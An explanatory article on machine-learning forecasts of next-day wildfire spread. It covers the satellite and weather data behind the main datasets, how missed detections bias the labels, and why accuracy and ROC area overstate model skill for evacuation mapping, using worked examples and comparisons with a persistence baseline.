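# Machine-learning prediction of wildfire spread, and how far it can be trusted for evacuation decisions

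## The prediction task and the evacuation decision

Wildfire spread prediction means forecasting where a fire that is already burning will go next. Fire agencies have long done this with equations for fuel, wind and slope. In recent years researchers have also trained machine-learning models, which learn their own rules from satellite records of thousands of earlier fires. Many of these models use a map of today's fire and data on weather, terrain and vegetation to estimate how likely each square of the map is to contain fire tomorrow.

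Evacuation is one of the intended uses of wildfire-spread models. *DailyWildfireCAN* (Ettahri, Radi Abdelwahed and colleagues, 2026) gives timely evacuation decisions as a reason for building a Canadian dataset, after a 2023 season in which about 15 million hectares burned. In the United States, wildfires kill 12 people in an average year, according to *Wildfire Management* (Howard, 2025), which was presented to Congress for the Government Accountability Office. Some years are much worse, and the Eaton and Palisades fires of January 2025 killed 31 people in Los Angeles County alone. When an evacuation decision relies on a forecast map, a family may still stay in a house that burns or leave one that the fire never reaches.

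### How a wildfire spreads

A wildfire spreads by heating nearby fuel, meaning any living or dead plant material that can ignite. The heat has to drive out the water in the fuel before it burns, so the National Park Service's *Wildland Fire Behavior*, a primer for students, treats moisture as the most important property of a fuel. Spacing also matters, because pieces that lie close together ignite one another but burn poorly if they are too close for air to circulate.

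Wind brings oxygen and pushes the flames towards fresh fuel. On a slope, hot air rises ahead of the fire and dries and warms the vegetation above it, so a fire that starts at the foot of a steep hill climbs fast. Fires spread faster in the warm part of the day and slow towards evening, as the air cools and grows humid and fine fuels take up moisture, according to Oregon State University Extension's *The Effects of Topography, Weather, and Fuel on Fire Behavior* (2023). Much of a day's growth can therefore fall within a few hours. A windstorm can override this daily pattern, as when the Eaton Fire burned through Altadena at night.

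A surface fire burns grass, low plants and fallen branches. Where shrubs and low limbs connect the ground to the canopy, the fire can climb and become a crown fire, which spreads from treetop to treetop. The National Park Service's *Wildland Fire Spread and Suppression* describes crown fires as very difficult to control; many stop only when the forest changes and the fuel runs out.

Embers can spread a fire to places that it does not border. Radiant heat from flames can ignite a building up to 100 metres away, according to NIST, the US standards institute, but burning fragments carried up by the wind can land several kilometres ahead of the main fire and start new ones. Inside Climate News put the distance at two to three miles in the Los Angeles fires. On a map with cells 1 km wide, that is a jump of three to five cells. Other embers blow along near the ground, which *Statistical Models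 of Ember Wash and Their Impact on Wildfire Area Growth* (2026) calls *ember wash*. The paper notes that most standard spread models do not represent ember wash explicitly, although it can play a large part in how a fire grows.

### The next-day task

*Next Day Wildfire Spread* (Huot, Hu and colleagues, 2021) defines a version of the problem that later work has used as a benchmark. Each example covers a 64 km by 64 km square of the United States, divided into 4,096 cells 1 km wide. For day *t*, the model receives twelve layers of data. One is that day's fire mask, a map that marks each cell as fire, no fire or unknown. The other eleven are elevation, wind speed, wind direction, minimum and maximum temperature, humidity, precipitation, a drought index, a vegetation index, population density and the "energy release component", a measure of how intensely the available fuel could burn. The label,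 which is the answer the model is trained to predict, is the fire mask for day *t* + 1. Training and scoring skip the unknown cells, where cloud or missing data left the satellite record blank.

The output is a number between 0 and 1 for each cell. In the notation of *Conformal Risk Control for Safety-Critical Wildfire Evacuation Mapping* (2026),

$$\hat{p}_{ij} = f_\theta(x)_{ij} \in [0,1],$$

where *x* is the stack of input layers, *f* is the model with its learned parameters θ, and *i* and *j* give the cell's row and column. A value of 0.3 is meant as a 30% chance of active fire in that cell tomorrow. Newer datasets have mostly changed the grid and the length of the history. WildfireSpreadTS, which Sebastian Gerard, Yu Zhao and Josephine Sullivan published in 2023, uses cells of 375 m. *From Next Day Wildfire to Next Days Wildfire* (2026) uses a 200 m grid on several continents and supplies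 five days of observations, today and the four before it.

Huot and colleagues collected 18,545 examples, each with at least one burning cell on day *t*. The fire mask grew overnight in 58% of them and shrank in 39%. It can shrink because it marks active fire rather than all burned ground. Cells drop out of the mask when they burn out or when the satellite no longer detects fire in them, so a model of active fire has to predict where the fire dies down as well as where it arrives.

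Ettahri and colleagues chose a different target, the area that burns for the first time. If $C_t$ is the map of everything burned up to day *t*, their label is

$$Y_{t+1}(i,j) = 1 \text{ when } C_t(i,j) = 0 \text{ and } C_{t+1}(i,j) = 1,$$

and 0 otherwise. This is closer to what a household wants to know. A cell that smoulders for a second day adds little to the decision to leave. A cell that catches fire and burns out between two satellite passes may never appear in an active-fire mask, and yet anyone living there was in danger. The main US benchmarks nevertheless use active fire.

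Several other tasks use the same satellites and much of the same vocabulary as spread prediction. Ignition prediction, also called fire occurrence prediction, concerns fires that have not yet started. In CanadaFireSat, one of the datasets that Ettahri and colleagues review, the task is to predict the chance of any fire in a square 2.64 km wide over the next eight days. *Set Prediction for Next-Day Active Fire Forecasting* (2026) presents a model that predicts the centres of fire clusters across fire regions worldwide. The model does not start from a particular fire, so this is not spread prediction, although the title suggests it. Detection means finding a fire that has already started. California's AI system, which monitors more than 1,100 cameras, detected over 1,200 confirmed fires in 2023, according to Howard. Burned-area mapping outlines the ground that a fire has burned. A high score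 on any of these tasks is weak evidence of how well a model predicts tomorrow's fire from today's.

Agencies were already using physics-based simulators when machine-learning models arrived, and have now used them for more than 50 years. A common one in the United States, the Rothermel surface fire spread model, uses wind, slope, the amount of living and dead fuel, and the fuel's moisture. It calculates the fire's speed by comparing the heat the fire gives off with the heat needed to ignite the fuel beside it. An analyst can use that speed to estimate when the fire will reach a road or a town, which a single probability for the whole of the next day does not provide. The NWCG's *Fire Behavior Field Reference Guide, PMS 437*, a handbook for US fire managers, covers models of ignition, spread, intensity and crown fire. According to Howard, the most detailed physics-based models need data on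 the position and size of individual trees and often run too slowly for a live fire, while faster ones leave out some of the complexity and are often less accurate. Howard called machine learning for fire spread a promising area in the early stages of development.

### Who orders an evacuation

In the United States, state law sets the powers to order an evacuation, and local officials generally use them. No national body decides when a town must leave. In California, police, sheriffs, fire departments and public health agencies are among those that may initiate an order, according to the City of Roseville's *Emergency Evacuation Terminology*.

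*Evacuation Warnings vs. Evacuation Orders*, from California's emergency office (Cal OES), defines a warning as notice of a potential threat to life or property. Residents under a warning should pack and prepare to leave, and those who need extra time or have large animals to move should leave at once. An order means the threat is immediate. It is a lawful directive to leave, and it closes the area to the public.

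An evacuation decision can involve several agencies. During the Palisades Fire, the county's fire and sheriff's departments identified the areas to clear and then passed them on for alerting. Reviewers found this process slow and convoluted, the Associated Press (2025) reported. McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) found the county's policies unclear and contradictory about who had authority over warnings and orders. Officials issued 90 warnings and 119 orders across the Palisades and Eaton fires. Firefighters suggested evacuating the area west of Lake Avenue in Altadena just before midnight on January 7, but the alerts went out hours later, according to PBS SoCal. A better forecast would not have shortened that delay, since the firefighters had already judged the area to be at risk.

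The county has since changed one rule, as Nicchitta (2026) told its supervisors in *Implementing After Action Report Recommendations*. Whenever the fire department puts a zone under an evacuation order, the neighbouring zones now go under a warning. This is a crude spread forecast, because it assumes that fire may move into any neighbouring zone.

In Australia, by contrast, state fire and emergency services publish warnings on a common three-level scale: Advice, Watch and Act, and Emergency Warning. At the top level, they can tell residents that it is too late to leave and that they should take shelter. In Victoria, evacuation is generally a recommendation, and many residents may lawfully stay to defend their homes. An Australian official with an uncertain forecast therefore has to consider whether people should leave and whether the roads will still be safe when they do.

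Under either system the official needs to know where the fire will be, when it will get there and how certain the forecast is. During the Eaton Fire, rapid spread, severe winds and a lack of information from aircraft made it hard for officials to work out which areas were at risk, according to MyNewsLA's *Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026), a news report on the state auditor's findings. Nine groups of evacuation zones received phone alerts only when the fire was within half a mile or had already arrived. All 19 people whose deaths officials attribute to the Eaton Fire died in those zones, although the auditors did not establish that late or missing alerts caused any death.

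Timing is harder for a next-day model to predict. Its map covers the whole of the next day, but officials have to order an evacuation early enough for everyone to get out. The model also needs a fire that satellites have already recorded. The Eaton Fire started in the evening and reached homes within hours, so a daily forecast would have had little or no data to work from when officials made their first decisions. Such a forecast is better suited to warnings than to orders, and to the later days of a long fire than to the first night.

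### Threshold, missed fire and false alarm

Deciding whether to evacuate takes more than a probability map. Gopakumar and Pannozzo (2026), in *WildfireSpreadBench*, point out that fire teams draw outlines on a map, and that drawing one requires choosing a threshold, the probability at or above which a cell counts as fire.

This invented map has sixteen cells, each 1 km wide. The fire is burning today in A2 and A3, on the western edge, and the wind blows from the west. The numbers are a model's probabilities of fire tomorrow, and "burns" marks the five cells where the satellite detects fire the next day.

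| | A (west) | B | C | D (east) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (north) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.60, burns | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.10, burns |
| 3 | 0.55, burns | 0.65, burns | 0.40, burns | 0.15 |
| 4 (south) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.5 the outline takes in A2, A3, B2 and B3. Cells C3 and D2 burn outside it, and each is a false negative. Cell B2 lies inside it and does not burn, which makes it a false positive. The false-negative rate is the number of burning cells missed divided by the number that burn, here 2 out of 5, or 40%. Lowering the threshold catches more fire and flags more land:

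| Threshold | Cells flagged | Burning cells missed | Flagged cells that do not burn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 of 5 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 1 of 5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 13 | 0 of 5 | 8 |

Suppose an ember started a spot fire in D2, three cells downwind of today's fire, where the model gave only a 10% chance of burning. As the last row shows, officials would have to flag thirteen of the sixteen cells to include D2.

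For a family in C3, the false negative means that officials saw no reason in the forecast to warn them. The family may go to bed without packing the car and learn of the fire during the night from an evacuation order or the smoke. If the roads have filled or someone in the household cannot move quickly, they may no longer have enough time to leave safely. A false negative in an uninhabited cell has no such consequence, but it counts the same in the score.

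The family in B2 leaves and comes back to an intact house. They may have paid for a motel, lost a day's wages or moved a frail relative unnecessarily. Repeated false alarms may also lead them to stay home in a later fire when the forecast is right. Gopakumar and Pannozzo cite research on weather warnings in which repeated false alarms lowered trust in later warnings.

Even so, a false positive on the map can correspond to a justified evacuation. Firefighters may have stopped the fire at the edge of B2, and Huot and colleagues acknowledge that suppression affects their labels in this way. In that case, the family was in danger and was right to leave, but the prediction is still scored as an error.

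## What the satellites, weather records and terrain maps supply

Huot and colleagues built Next Day Wildfire Spread from existing public data. They preferred regularly updated sources so that a model trained on them could later run on a live fire. The sources vary widely in spatial resolution and measurement frequency.

| Layer | Source | Width of one measurement | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire mask | MODIS, a NASA satellite sensor | 1 km | daily |
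| Temperature, rain, humidity, wind | GRIDMET, a US weather record | 4 km | daily |
| Energy release component | GRIDMET | 4 km | daily |
| Drought index | GRIDMET Drought | 4 km | every 5 days |
| Vegetation index | VIIRS, a newer satellite sensor | 500 m | every 8 days |
| Elevation | Space shuttle radar survey | 30 m | none |
| Population density | Gridded Population of the World | 1 km | every 5 years |

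### Active-fire detections

Burning vegetation gives off far more mid-infrared radiation than the ground around it, so a satellite sensor can detect a fire that fills only a small part of a cell. MODIS records fire in cells 1 km wide (100 hectares), and VIIRS in cells 375 m wide (about 14 hectares). A fire mask does not record how much of a cell is burning, so one burning hillside can look the same in a MODIS mask as 100 hectares of burning forest.

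Both sensors fly on satellites that circle the Earth from pole to pole and pass over any one place only a few times a day. Gerard, Zhao and Sullivan report in *WildfireSpreadTS* that VIIRS provides two to four observations a day, depending on latitude. They merge each day's detections, from midnight to midnight, into a single mask. For each burning cell, the input mask keeps the hour of the latest detection, so a model can tell fire detected at 2 a.m. from fire detected at 1 p.m. They also discard detections that the VIIRS product rates low-confidence, which removes false fires and probably some real ones.

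### Weather and fuel dryness

One GRIDMET value covers sixteen cells of a 1 km fire map. Huot and colleagues interpolate between the values, which smooths the weather data but adds no measurements. A wind that funnels down a single canyon does not show up in the data.

Averaging over the day loses more information. Suppose the wind blows at 10 km/h for twenty hours and at 70 km/h for the other four. The daily average is 20 km/h, the same as on a day with a steady 20 km/h wind, although the fire may have reached a town during those four hours. Huot and colleagues acknowledge that the GRIDMET data are too coarse, in both space and time, to capture the local winds that drive a fire.

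The weather data also come from day *t*, while the model has to predict the fire on day *t* + 1. If a front arrives overnight and changes the wind direction, none of the twelve layers records it. Gerard and colleagues therefore add a forecast for the coming day from the US Global Forecast System. Its cells are nearly 28 km wide, so one forecast value covers about 5,500 cells of their fire map. Adding the forecast did not improve their baseline models.

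Two other layers are proxies for how dry the fuel is. The drought index tracks how dry an area has been over a period longer than a day. The energy release component, from the US National Fire Danger Rating System, reflects the moisture of all the fuels that could feed a fire. Both are calculations, not measurements of the moisture in the plants in a particular cell.

### Vegetation, terrain and population

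The vegetation layer is the normalised difference vegetation index, or NDVI. Healthy leaves reflect near-infrared light (NIR) and absorb red light, so the index compares the two:

$$\text{NDVI} = \frac{\text{NIR} - \text{Red}}{\text{NIR} + \text{Red}}$$

Dense green plants have index values towards 1, and bare or burned ground has values near 0. The index is a much better guide to how green a cell is than to how much fuel it holds. A lush meadow and a pine forest, for example, can have similar values but burn very differently.

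An index updated every eight days can also be out of date during a long fire, because it may still show forest where the ground burned the week before. Gerard and colleagues add three bands of daily VIIRS imagery, which help separate burned ground from living vegetation and show where there is cloud and smoke.

Elevation loses the most detail when the data are converted to a 1 km grid. The shuttle radar survey has a height for every 30 m, so each 1 km cell replaces more than 1,100 heights with one. A ravine that would carry a fire quickly uphill can fit inside a single cell and be lost. Next Day Wildfire Spread also has no layer for slope, so a model has to derive it from height differences between neighbouring cells. Gerard and colleagues supply slope directly, along with aspect, the compass direction a slope faces.

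Huot and colleagues include population as an input because humans cause 84% of fires and because it bears on how severe the risk is. Gerard and colleagues leave it out, reasoning that human activity mostly affects where fires start. Population may still help predict spread indirectly, if crews fight hardest near homes.

### How one sample comes together

To build a sample, Huot and colleagues start with a place and a day on which MODIS detected fire, treating fires more than 10 km apart as separate. They then cut out a square 64 km on each side, with the fire roughly in the middle.

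Next they add the other eleven layers for the same square. They reduce the elevation and vegetation data to 1 km resolution and interpolate the weather and drought data to the same resolution. They average the weather over day *t* and, for layers that change slowly, take the latest value available on that day. They use the MODIS mask for day *t* + 1 as the label.

The finished sample has twelve layers of 4,096 cells, or 49,152 input numbers, but this count overstates the information in the sample. The weather data has a resolution of 4 km, so a square of this size contains only about 256 separate values for each weather variable, and the rest are interpolated.

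Some of the raw values were physically impossible, so the team limited each layer to a plausible range before rescaling it. During training, they also cropped the samples to random 32 km squares, because a model could otherwise learn to expect fire in the middle of the map.

Repeating the process for the contiguous United States from 2012 to 2020 gives the 18,545 samples. They assign whole weeks at random to training or testing and leave a one-day gap between weeks. A fire that burns for a month can therefore supply both training and test samples, which makes the test easier than one on new fires would be.

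The fire grows in only 58% of these samples, but growth here means more burning cells, regardless of their positions. If ten cells go out and eight new ones catch fire, the sample counts as a shrinking fire, even though the fire has spread to eight square kilometres of new ground.

### Larger and finer datasets

Later datasets have smaller cells, and most follow each fire for several days. Next Day Wildfire Spread is in the first row for comparison.

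| Dataset | Region | Period | Size | Cell width | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next Day Wildfire Spread (2021) | United States | 2012–2020 | 18,545 samples | 1 km | active fire |
| WildfireSpreadTS (2023) | Western United States | 2018–2021 | 607 fires, 13,607 daily images | 375 m | active fire |
| WSTS+ (2025) | United States, mostly the west | 2016–2023 | 1,005 fires, 24,462 daily images | 375 m | active fire |
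| AFSeq (2026) | Eight countries | 2023–2026 | 1,194 fires, 13,842 daily images | 200 m | active fire |
| DailyWildfireCAN (2026) | Canada | 2017–2024 | 2,440 fires, 81,271 samples | 90 m | newly burned area |

WildfireSpreadTS has 23 layers for each day. Gerard and colleagues chose the fires by searching GlobFire, a global record of burned areas, for US fires larger than 1,000 hectares. They discarded 948, almost all because VIIRS had detected no active fire on the recorded dates, and kept the other 607. Most of the discarded fires were in the central states and Florida, so only western fires remain.

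Some of those 948 fires may never have existed, since the coarser satellite data behind GlobFire can contain false detections. Gerard and colleagues also point to the time between satellite passes. If that explains many of the missing fires, the dataset leaves out fires that burned quickly and went out before VIIRS passed over, and fast fires give residents the least time to leave.

Lahrichi, Bova and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Time Series Wildfire Spread Prediction*, extended WildfireSpreadTS into WSTS+ by adding the fires of 2016, 2017, 2022 and 2023. GlobFire ended in 2021, so for 2022 and 2023 they used a US record that gives the date a fire started but not the date it ended. They collected 30 days of images from each start date, plus four days on either side, however long the fire burned.

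Lahrichi and colleagues nearly doubled the number of images, but the number of burning cells rose by only 40%. Dividing the published totals gives about 138 burning cells per image in the original dataset and about 70 in the added years. The difference could come from smaller fires or from images taken after a fire had gone out.

AFSeq, the dataset in *From Next Day Wildfire to Next Days Wildfire*, covers fires of 300 hectares or more in the United States, Chile, Argentina, Bolivia, Portugal, Spain, France and Italy. The median fire has nine days of observations and a final burned area of 2,300 hectares, compared with 19 days and 5,900 hectares in WildfireSpreadTS. Smaller fires matter for evacuation because every large fire starts small, and an early forecast leaves more time to act.

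AFSeq covers fires outside the United States, where GRIDMET is unavailable, so it lacks GRIDMET's drought index and energy release component. Most of its weather data comes from ERA5-Land, a global reconstruction of past weather with cells 9 km wide. The 200 m fire map is also less precise than its cell size suggests, because the detections still come from VIIRS at 375 m and each one covers about three and a half AFSeq cells.

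DailyWildfireCAN, which Ettahri and colleagues released in November 2026, has the finest grid in the table. Its 33 features include the height, biomass and species of the trees, which give more information about the fuel than greenness does. It covers 2,274 fires larger than 500 hectares. The team started with 2,440 and removed fires that lasted a single day and samples with missing data.

These fine cells also contain much coarser data. The weather comes from ERA5-Land, so one weather value covers 10,000 cells of the fire map. Each map is 23 km wide and covers less area than seven weather cells. Humidity and wind speed are noon values, which can miss a windstorm that arrives in the evening. The satellite images of the ground have cells of 10 to 60 m, but the latest usable image may be up to 29 days old because of cloud and the gaps between passes.

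Ettahri and colleagues also had to correct their maps of forest disturbance, which mark past fires and logging. The maps came from a retrospective analysis, so they could already show the final burned area of a fire the model was supposed to predict. The researchers rebuilt the wildfire layer using only fires from earlier years. With the original maps, a model could have scored well in testing and then failed on a fire still burning, for which no such map exists.

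A finer dataset alone does not make a model ready for emergencies. Nobody has yet validated the DailyWildfireCAN models in the field for operational forecasting, according to Mila's announcement of 30 November 2026, published on WebWire as *Using AI to predict where wildfires will spread tomorrow*.

### What the labels get wrong

The labels a model learns from are imperfect records of where the fire went. The first problem is that active-fire detections may not cover all the ground a fire has reached, which is what fire crews outline with a perimeter. A fire that runs across 5 km of grass in an afternoon may leave detections only where something is still burning that night.

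The timing of the passes makes this worse. Huot and colleagues point out that MODIS does not sample the late afternoon, when conditions most favour a fire's growth. VIIRS leaves a similar gap because it passes over in the early afternoon and again after midnight. A fire that surged at 5 p.m. may have calmed down or burned out in places by the night pass.

Cloud and smoke hide other fires. Next Day Wildfire Spread deals with part of this problem by marking cloudy cells as "unknown". Gerard and colleagues use a VIIRS product that lists detected fires but doesn't record which places the sensor could not observe. When they turn the list into a mask, a burning cell under thick cloud is labelled as having no fire.

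In one series that Gerard and colleagues show, VIIRS detected no fire on some days in the middle of the fire, but did detect fire on days outside the official dates. They also tested the persistence baseline, a forecast that tomorrow's fire will be exactly where today's is. It did worse when it used only the day's last detections than when it used all of them, even though the last detections should leave out cells that had already stopped burning. One likely reason is that the last pass covered different ground or missed some of the fire.

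Labels based on burned area avoid some of these problems, but the day a cell burned is less certain. The labels in DailyWildfireCAN come from the Canadian Fire Spread Dataset, which starts with the final outline of each fire and uses MODIS and VIIRS detections to estimate the day each cell burned. A cell that burned between two satellite passes therefore still counts as burned, but the method has to fill in the time between detections. If it assigns the wrong day, a correct forecast can be scored as a false positive on one day and a false negative on the next.

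Ettahri and colleagues tested how much small position errors matter by widening the burned area in the labels by one cell (90 m) and rescoring existing predictions from two models. Both models scored slightly better. Some of the apparent mistakes may therefore be small differences in where the fire's edge was placed, although a predicted fire cell is also more likely to fall inside a larger burned area.

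Other errors arise because MODIS does not distinguish a wildfire from a prescribed burn, which crews light to clear fuel and keep within set limits. Huot and colleagues do not separate the two. AFSeq requires that at least half of the burned land not be cropland, which removes many farm fires but not prescribed burns in forests.

Even when every detection is correct, the labels show where a fire went while crews were fighting it, and none of these datasets records fire lines, aircraft or the number of firefighters. If crews usually stop fires at the edge of a town, a model can learn to predict that fires will stop there even without crews. It will then underestimate the spread on a day when wind grounds the aircraft or several fires leave too few crews for each.

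### Errors that teach a model to miss fire

The satellite record is more likely to omit a real fire than to include a false one, so many of its errors go in one direction rather than randomly in both. Huot and colleagues describe the MODIS detection method as conservative, especially at night and under cloud.

The effect on the probabilities is easy to calculate. If false detections are rare, the chance that a cell's label says "fire" is

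$$P(\text{labelled fire}) = P(\text{burns}) \times P(\text{detected} \mid \text{burns}).$$

Suppose a cell has a 40% chance of burning and the satellite detects 70% of the fires in cells like it. Only 28% of such cells have a fire label, so a model that fits its training data perfectly gives the cell a probability of 0.28. With a threshold of 0.3, the cell falls outside the outline, and a family there would get no warning from the map even though the true risk is 40%.

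Detection rates also vary from fire to fire and are probably lowest for fast fires in light fuel, fires that peak in the late afternoon and fires under heavy smoke. A model trained on these labels will therefore tend to understate risk most in some of the situations where people have the least time to get out.

Ordinary testing does not reveal errors caused by gaps in the satellite record, because the test labels have the same gaps. Where the satellite missed a fire, a model that correctly predicts it is charged with a false positive, while a prediction of no fire counts as correct. To find such errors, researchers would have to compare the forecasts with an independent record, such as perimeters mapped from aircraft.

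Prescribed burns and fire suppression also lead the model to predict too little spread, because they add examples in which fire stayed put although the weather and fuel would have let it spread. Marking a cell as unknown when the satellite cannot see it does much less harm than marking it as unburned, because the model then learns nothing from that cell.

Large cells can have the opposite effect and exaggerate the area on fire. A small fire in one corner of a 1 km cell marks all 100 hectares as burning. This can lead to unnecessary warnings, but it doesn't reveal fires that no satellite detected.

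Missed detections also make the forecast worse by leaving gaps in the model's input. The model starts from today's fire mask, so if the mask lacks a spot fire that began under smoke, the model is unlikely to predict fire around it tomorrow. Fixing that forecast requires a more complete map of today's fire, which better training labels would not provide.

### FireSat and other newer satellites

More frequent observations would fix several of these problems. AFSeq combines VIIRS data from two satellites that pass 50 minutes apart. The second pass can detect fire that drifting smoke hid from the first, but it comes too soon afterward to cover the late afternoon. Weather satellites in fixed positions above the equator, such as the American GOES series, observe the same area every few minutes, but their cells are about 2 km wide, too coarse to show which side of a town is burning.

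Researchers can also estimate how a fire grew between satellite passes. WildfireCube, one of the datasets that Ettahri and colleagues review, interpolates satellite detections into maps of fire growth at three-hour intervals on a 30 m grid, but it covers only 13 fires.

FireSat is a planned constellation of more than 50 satellites designed to find and track wildfires. The non-profit Earth Fire Alliance leads the project with Google and the satellite company Muon Space. A prototype went into orbit in March 2025, when the plan was to launch the first three operational satellites in 2026 and complete the constellation around 2030. In September 2026, *Ask a Scientist* (Lanquist, 2026) still described scanning the world every 20 minutes for car-sized fires as something Google Research was exploring.

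At that rate, satellites would observe a fire about 72 times a day, compared with two to four times for VIIRS. A late-afternoon run would appear in the record as it happened, and a spot fire could enter today's mask while still small. Thick cloud would still block the view, and the labels would still show fires that crews had fought. None of the five datasets above uses FireSat data, and researchers will need several seasons of it to train a spread model on a range of fires comparable to that in Next Day Wildfire Spread, which has nine years of MODIS records.

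## Why accuracy misleads when few cells burn

Accuracy, the share of cells that a forecast gets right, is a poor score for a fire map because almost every cell has no fire and is easy to predict. Esparza, Ayanzadeh and colleagues (2026) report in *Modular Deep Learning Mechanisms for Auditable Next-Day Wildfire Spread Prediction* that 0.98% of the label cells in the Next Day Wildfire Spread dataset contain fire, 97.26% contain none and 1.77% are unknown. An average map of 4,096 cells with no cloud would therefore have about 41 burning cells.

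A forecast of no fire anywhere gets the other 4,055 cells right, so it is 99.0% accurate, but an official who relied on it would warn nobody. In WildfireSpreadTS, where about 0.1% of cells burn, the same forecast is 99.9% accurate.

### One map, scored by hand

Huot and colleagues trained a neural network on their dataset and published its precision (33.6%) and recall (43.1%). Applied to the map with 41 burning cells, and rounded to whole cells, those figures give the following counts:

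| | Burns tomorrow | Does not burn |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 35 |
| Not flagged | 23 | 4,020 |

The network correctly classifies 4,038 cells (18 burning and 4,020 not burning), an accuracy of 98.6%. The blank map scores higher even though it identifies none of the burning cells.

This happens because accuracy gives every error the same weight. The network makes 58 errors (23 misses and 35 false alarms), while the blank map makes 41. Flagging a group of cells raises accuracy only if more than half of them burn, so any forecast with a precision below 50% scores lower than the blank map, however many burning cells it finds. An official may well want to warn a neighbourhood that has a 20% chance of burning, but flagging it would usually lower the forecast's accuracy.

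Weather forecasters had the same problem in the 1880s. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from the Australian research centre CAWCR, points out that correct forecasts of "no tornado" dominate J. P. Finley's results.

### Measures that leave out the easy cells

The usual remedy is to ignore the cells that were correctly left unflagged. Write TP (true positives) for burning cells that the forecast flagged, FP for false positives, FN for false negatives and TN (true negatives) for the 4,020 easy cells. Then

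$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{18}{53} = 34\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{18}{41} = 44\%.$$

Rounding to whole cells explains the small differences from the published figures. The false-negative rate is 1 minus recall, here 56%.

Two other measures combine misses and false alarms in one number. F1, also called the Dice coefficient, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area where forecast and fire overlap by the total area that either one covers.

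$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN} = \frac{36}{94} = 0.38, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN} = \frac{18}{76} = 0.24$$

None of these formulas includes TN, so the blank map has a recall, F1 and IoU of zero. Its precision is undefined because it predicts no burned cells.

Gopakumar and Pannozzo point out that IoU always equals F1/(2 − F1), so either score can be calculated from the other, and reporting both does not amount to a second test of the model. Both scores also penalize a missed burning cell and a false alarm equally, which few people living in the mapped area would accept.

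### ROC area and average precision

All the measures so far depend on a threshold. Two common summaries cover every threshold at once, but they need a probability for each cell. The counts above don't include these probabilities, so the example below uses the sixteen-cell map from the first section, which does.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, which is the share of unburned cells that the forecast flags:

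$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}.$$

The area under this curve is the chance that a randomly chosen burning cell has a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen unburned one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The sixteen-cell map has 5 burning and 11 unburned cells, which make 55 pairs. The burning cell ranks higher in 44.5 of them, so the ROC area is 44.5/55, or 0.81.

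Average precision (AP) uses precision instead of the false-positive rate. Lower the threshold step by step, and at each step multiply the gain in recall by the precision at that point:

$$AP = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k,$$

where $R_k$ and $P_k$ are recall and precision at step *k*. On the sixteen-cell map, precision is 1/2 when the threshold is low enough to include the first burning cell, then 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. Reaching D2 takes thirteen flagged cells, so precision falls to 5/13. The average of the five values is an AP of 0.62. A model with no skill has an AP equal to the share of cells that burn, as *FireGraphNet* (2026), a study of 12-hour spread forecasts, explains. Here that is 5/16, or 0.31.

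Adding 84 cells of distant land puts the same sixteen cells in the corner of a larger map. The model gives each added cell a 0.01 probability of burning, and none burns.

| | 16 cells | 100 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 81% | 97% |
| ROC area | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| AP | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| AP of a model with no skill | 0.31 | 0.05 |

The forecast around the fire is the same, and the family in D2 is no safer. Yet the ROC area has risen from fair to nearly perfect, because every burning cell now also outranks 84 cells that nobody thought would burn. Lobo, Jiménez-Valverde and Real (2008), in *AUC*, warned ecologists about this effect in maps of where species live. They raise five objections to the ROC area and consider the influence of the map's extent the most important.

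On the 4,096-cell map, the network's 35 false alarms are two thirds of the cells it flags but only 0.9% of the 4,055 unburned cells, so they hardly show on an ROC curve. A false-positive rate of 10% still looks low on that curve but would mean about 400 false alarms for a fire of 41 cells. *Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* (2023) notes that even this rate may be too high for practical use when one class is very rare.

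A model can have a high ROC area and still miss most of the burning cells. *Conformal Risk Control for Safety-Critical Wildfire Evacuation Mapping* reports an ROC area of 0.969 for a small U-Net (a type of neural network that produces maps) on the Next Day Wildfire Spread data. At a threshold of 0.5, the model flags 0.7% of the map and misses 61% of the burning cells. This is possible because the ROC area depends only on the order of the probabilities. A burning cell with a probability of 0.05 can rank above nearly every other cell and still fall far below the threshold.

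Some statisticians defend the ROC area. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) finds "no grounds" for calling it misleading and argues that AP is lower for rare events because it measures something else. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that AP is not generally the better measure when one class is rare, and that it can favour improvements in groups where positive cases are more common. On a fire dataset, AP could therefore reward better forecasts of large fires more than better forecasts of small ones.

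The U-Net's ROC area of 0.969 correctly describes how well it ranks cells. But an official who has to evacuate the flagged area also needs to know how much of it will burn, which the ROC area does not measure. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to scoring image-analysis models, gives an example with an ROC area of 0.95 and an average precision (AP) of 0.32. For a fire map, the AP is the more useful warning, although it does not describe the map at the specific threshold an agency chooses.

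### The persistence baseline

An AP of 0.28 means little without a baseline. The usual one is persistence, which reuses today's fire mask as tomorrow's forecast and needs no training, weather data or computing power. An official would do as well with today's satellite map as with a model that cannot beat this baseline.

On Next Day Wildfire Spread, persistence, which predicts that the same cells will burn tomorrow as today, has a precision of 35.7% and a recall of 27.3%. This means that about 36% of the cells burning on one day are still burning the next, and that they make up only 27% of the next day's fire. The rest is in cells where the first day's mask shows no fire.

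On the 4,096-cell map, the three forecasts compare as follows:

| Forecast | Burning cells found | Missed | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fire anywhere | 0 | 41 | 0 | 99.0% | 0 |
| Persistence | 11 | 30 | 20 | 98.8% | 0.31 |
| Neural network | 18 | 23 | 35 | 98.6% | 0.38 |

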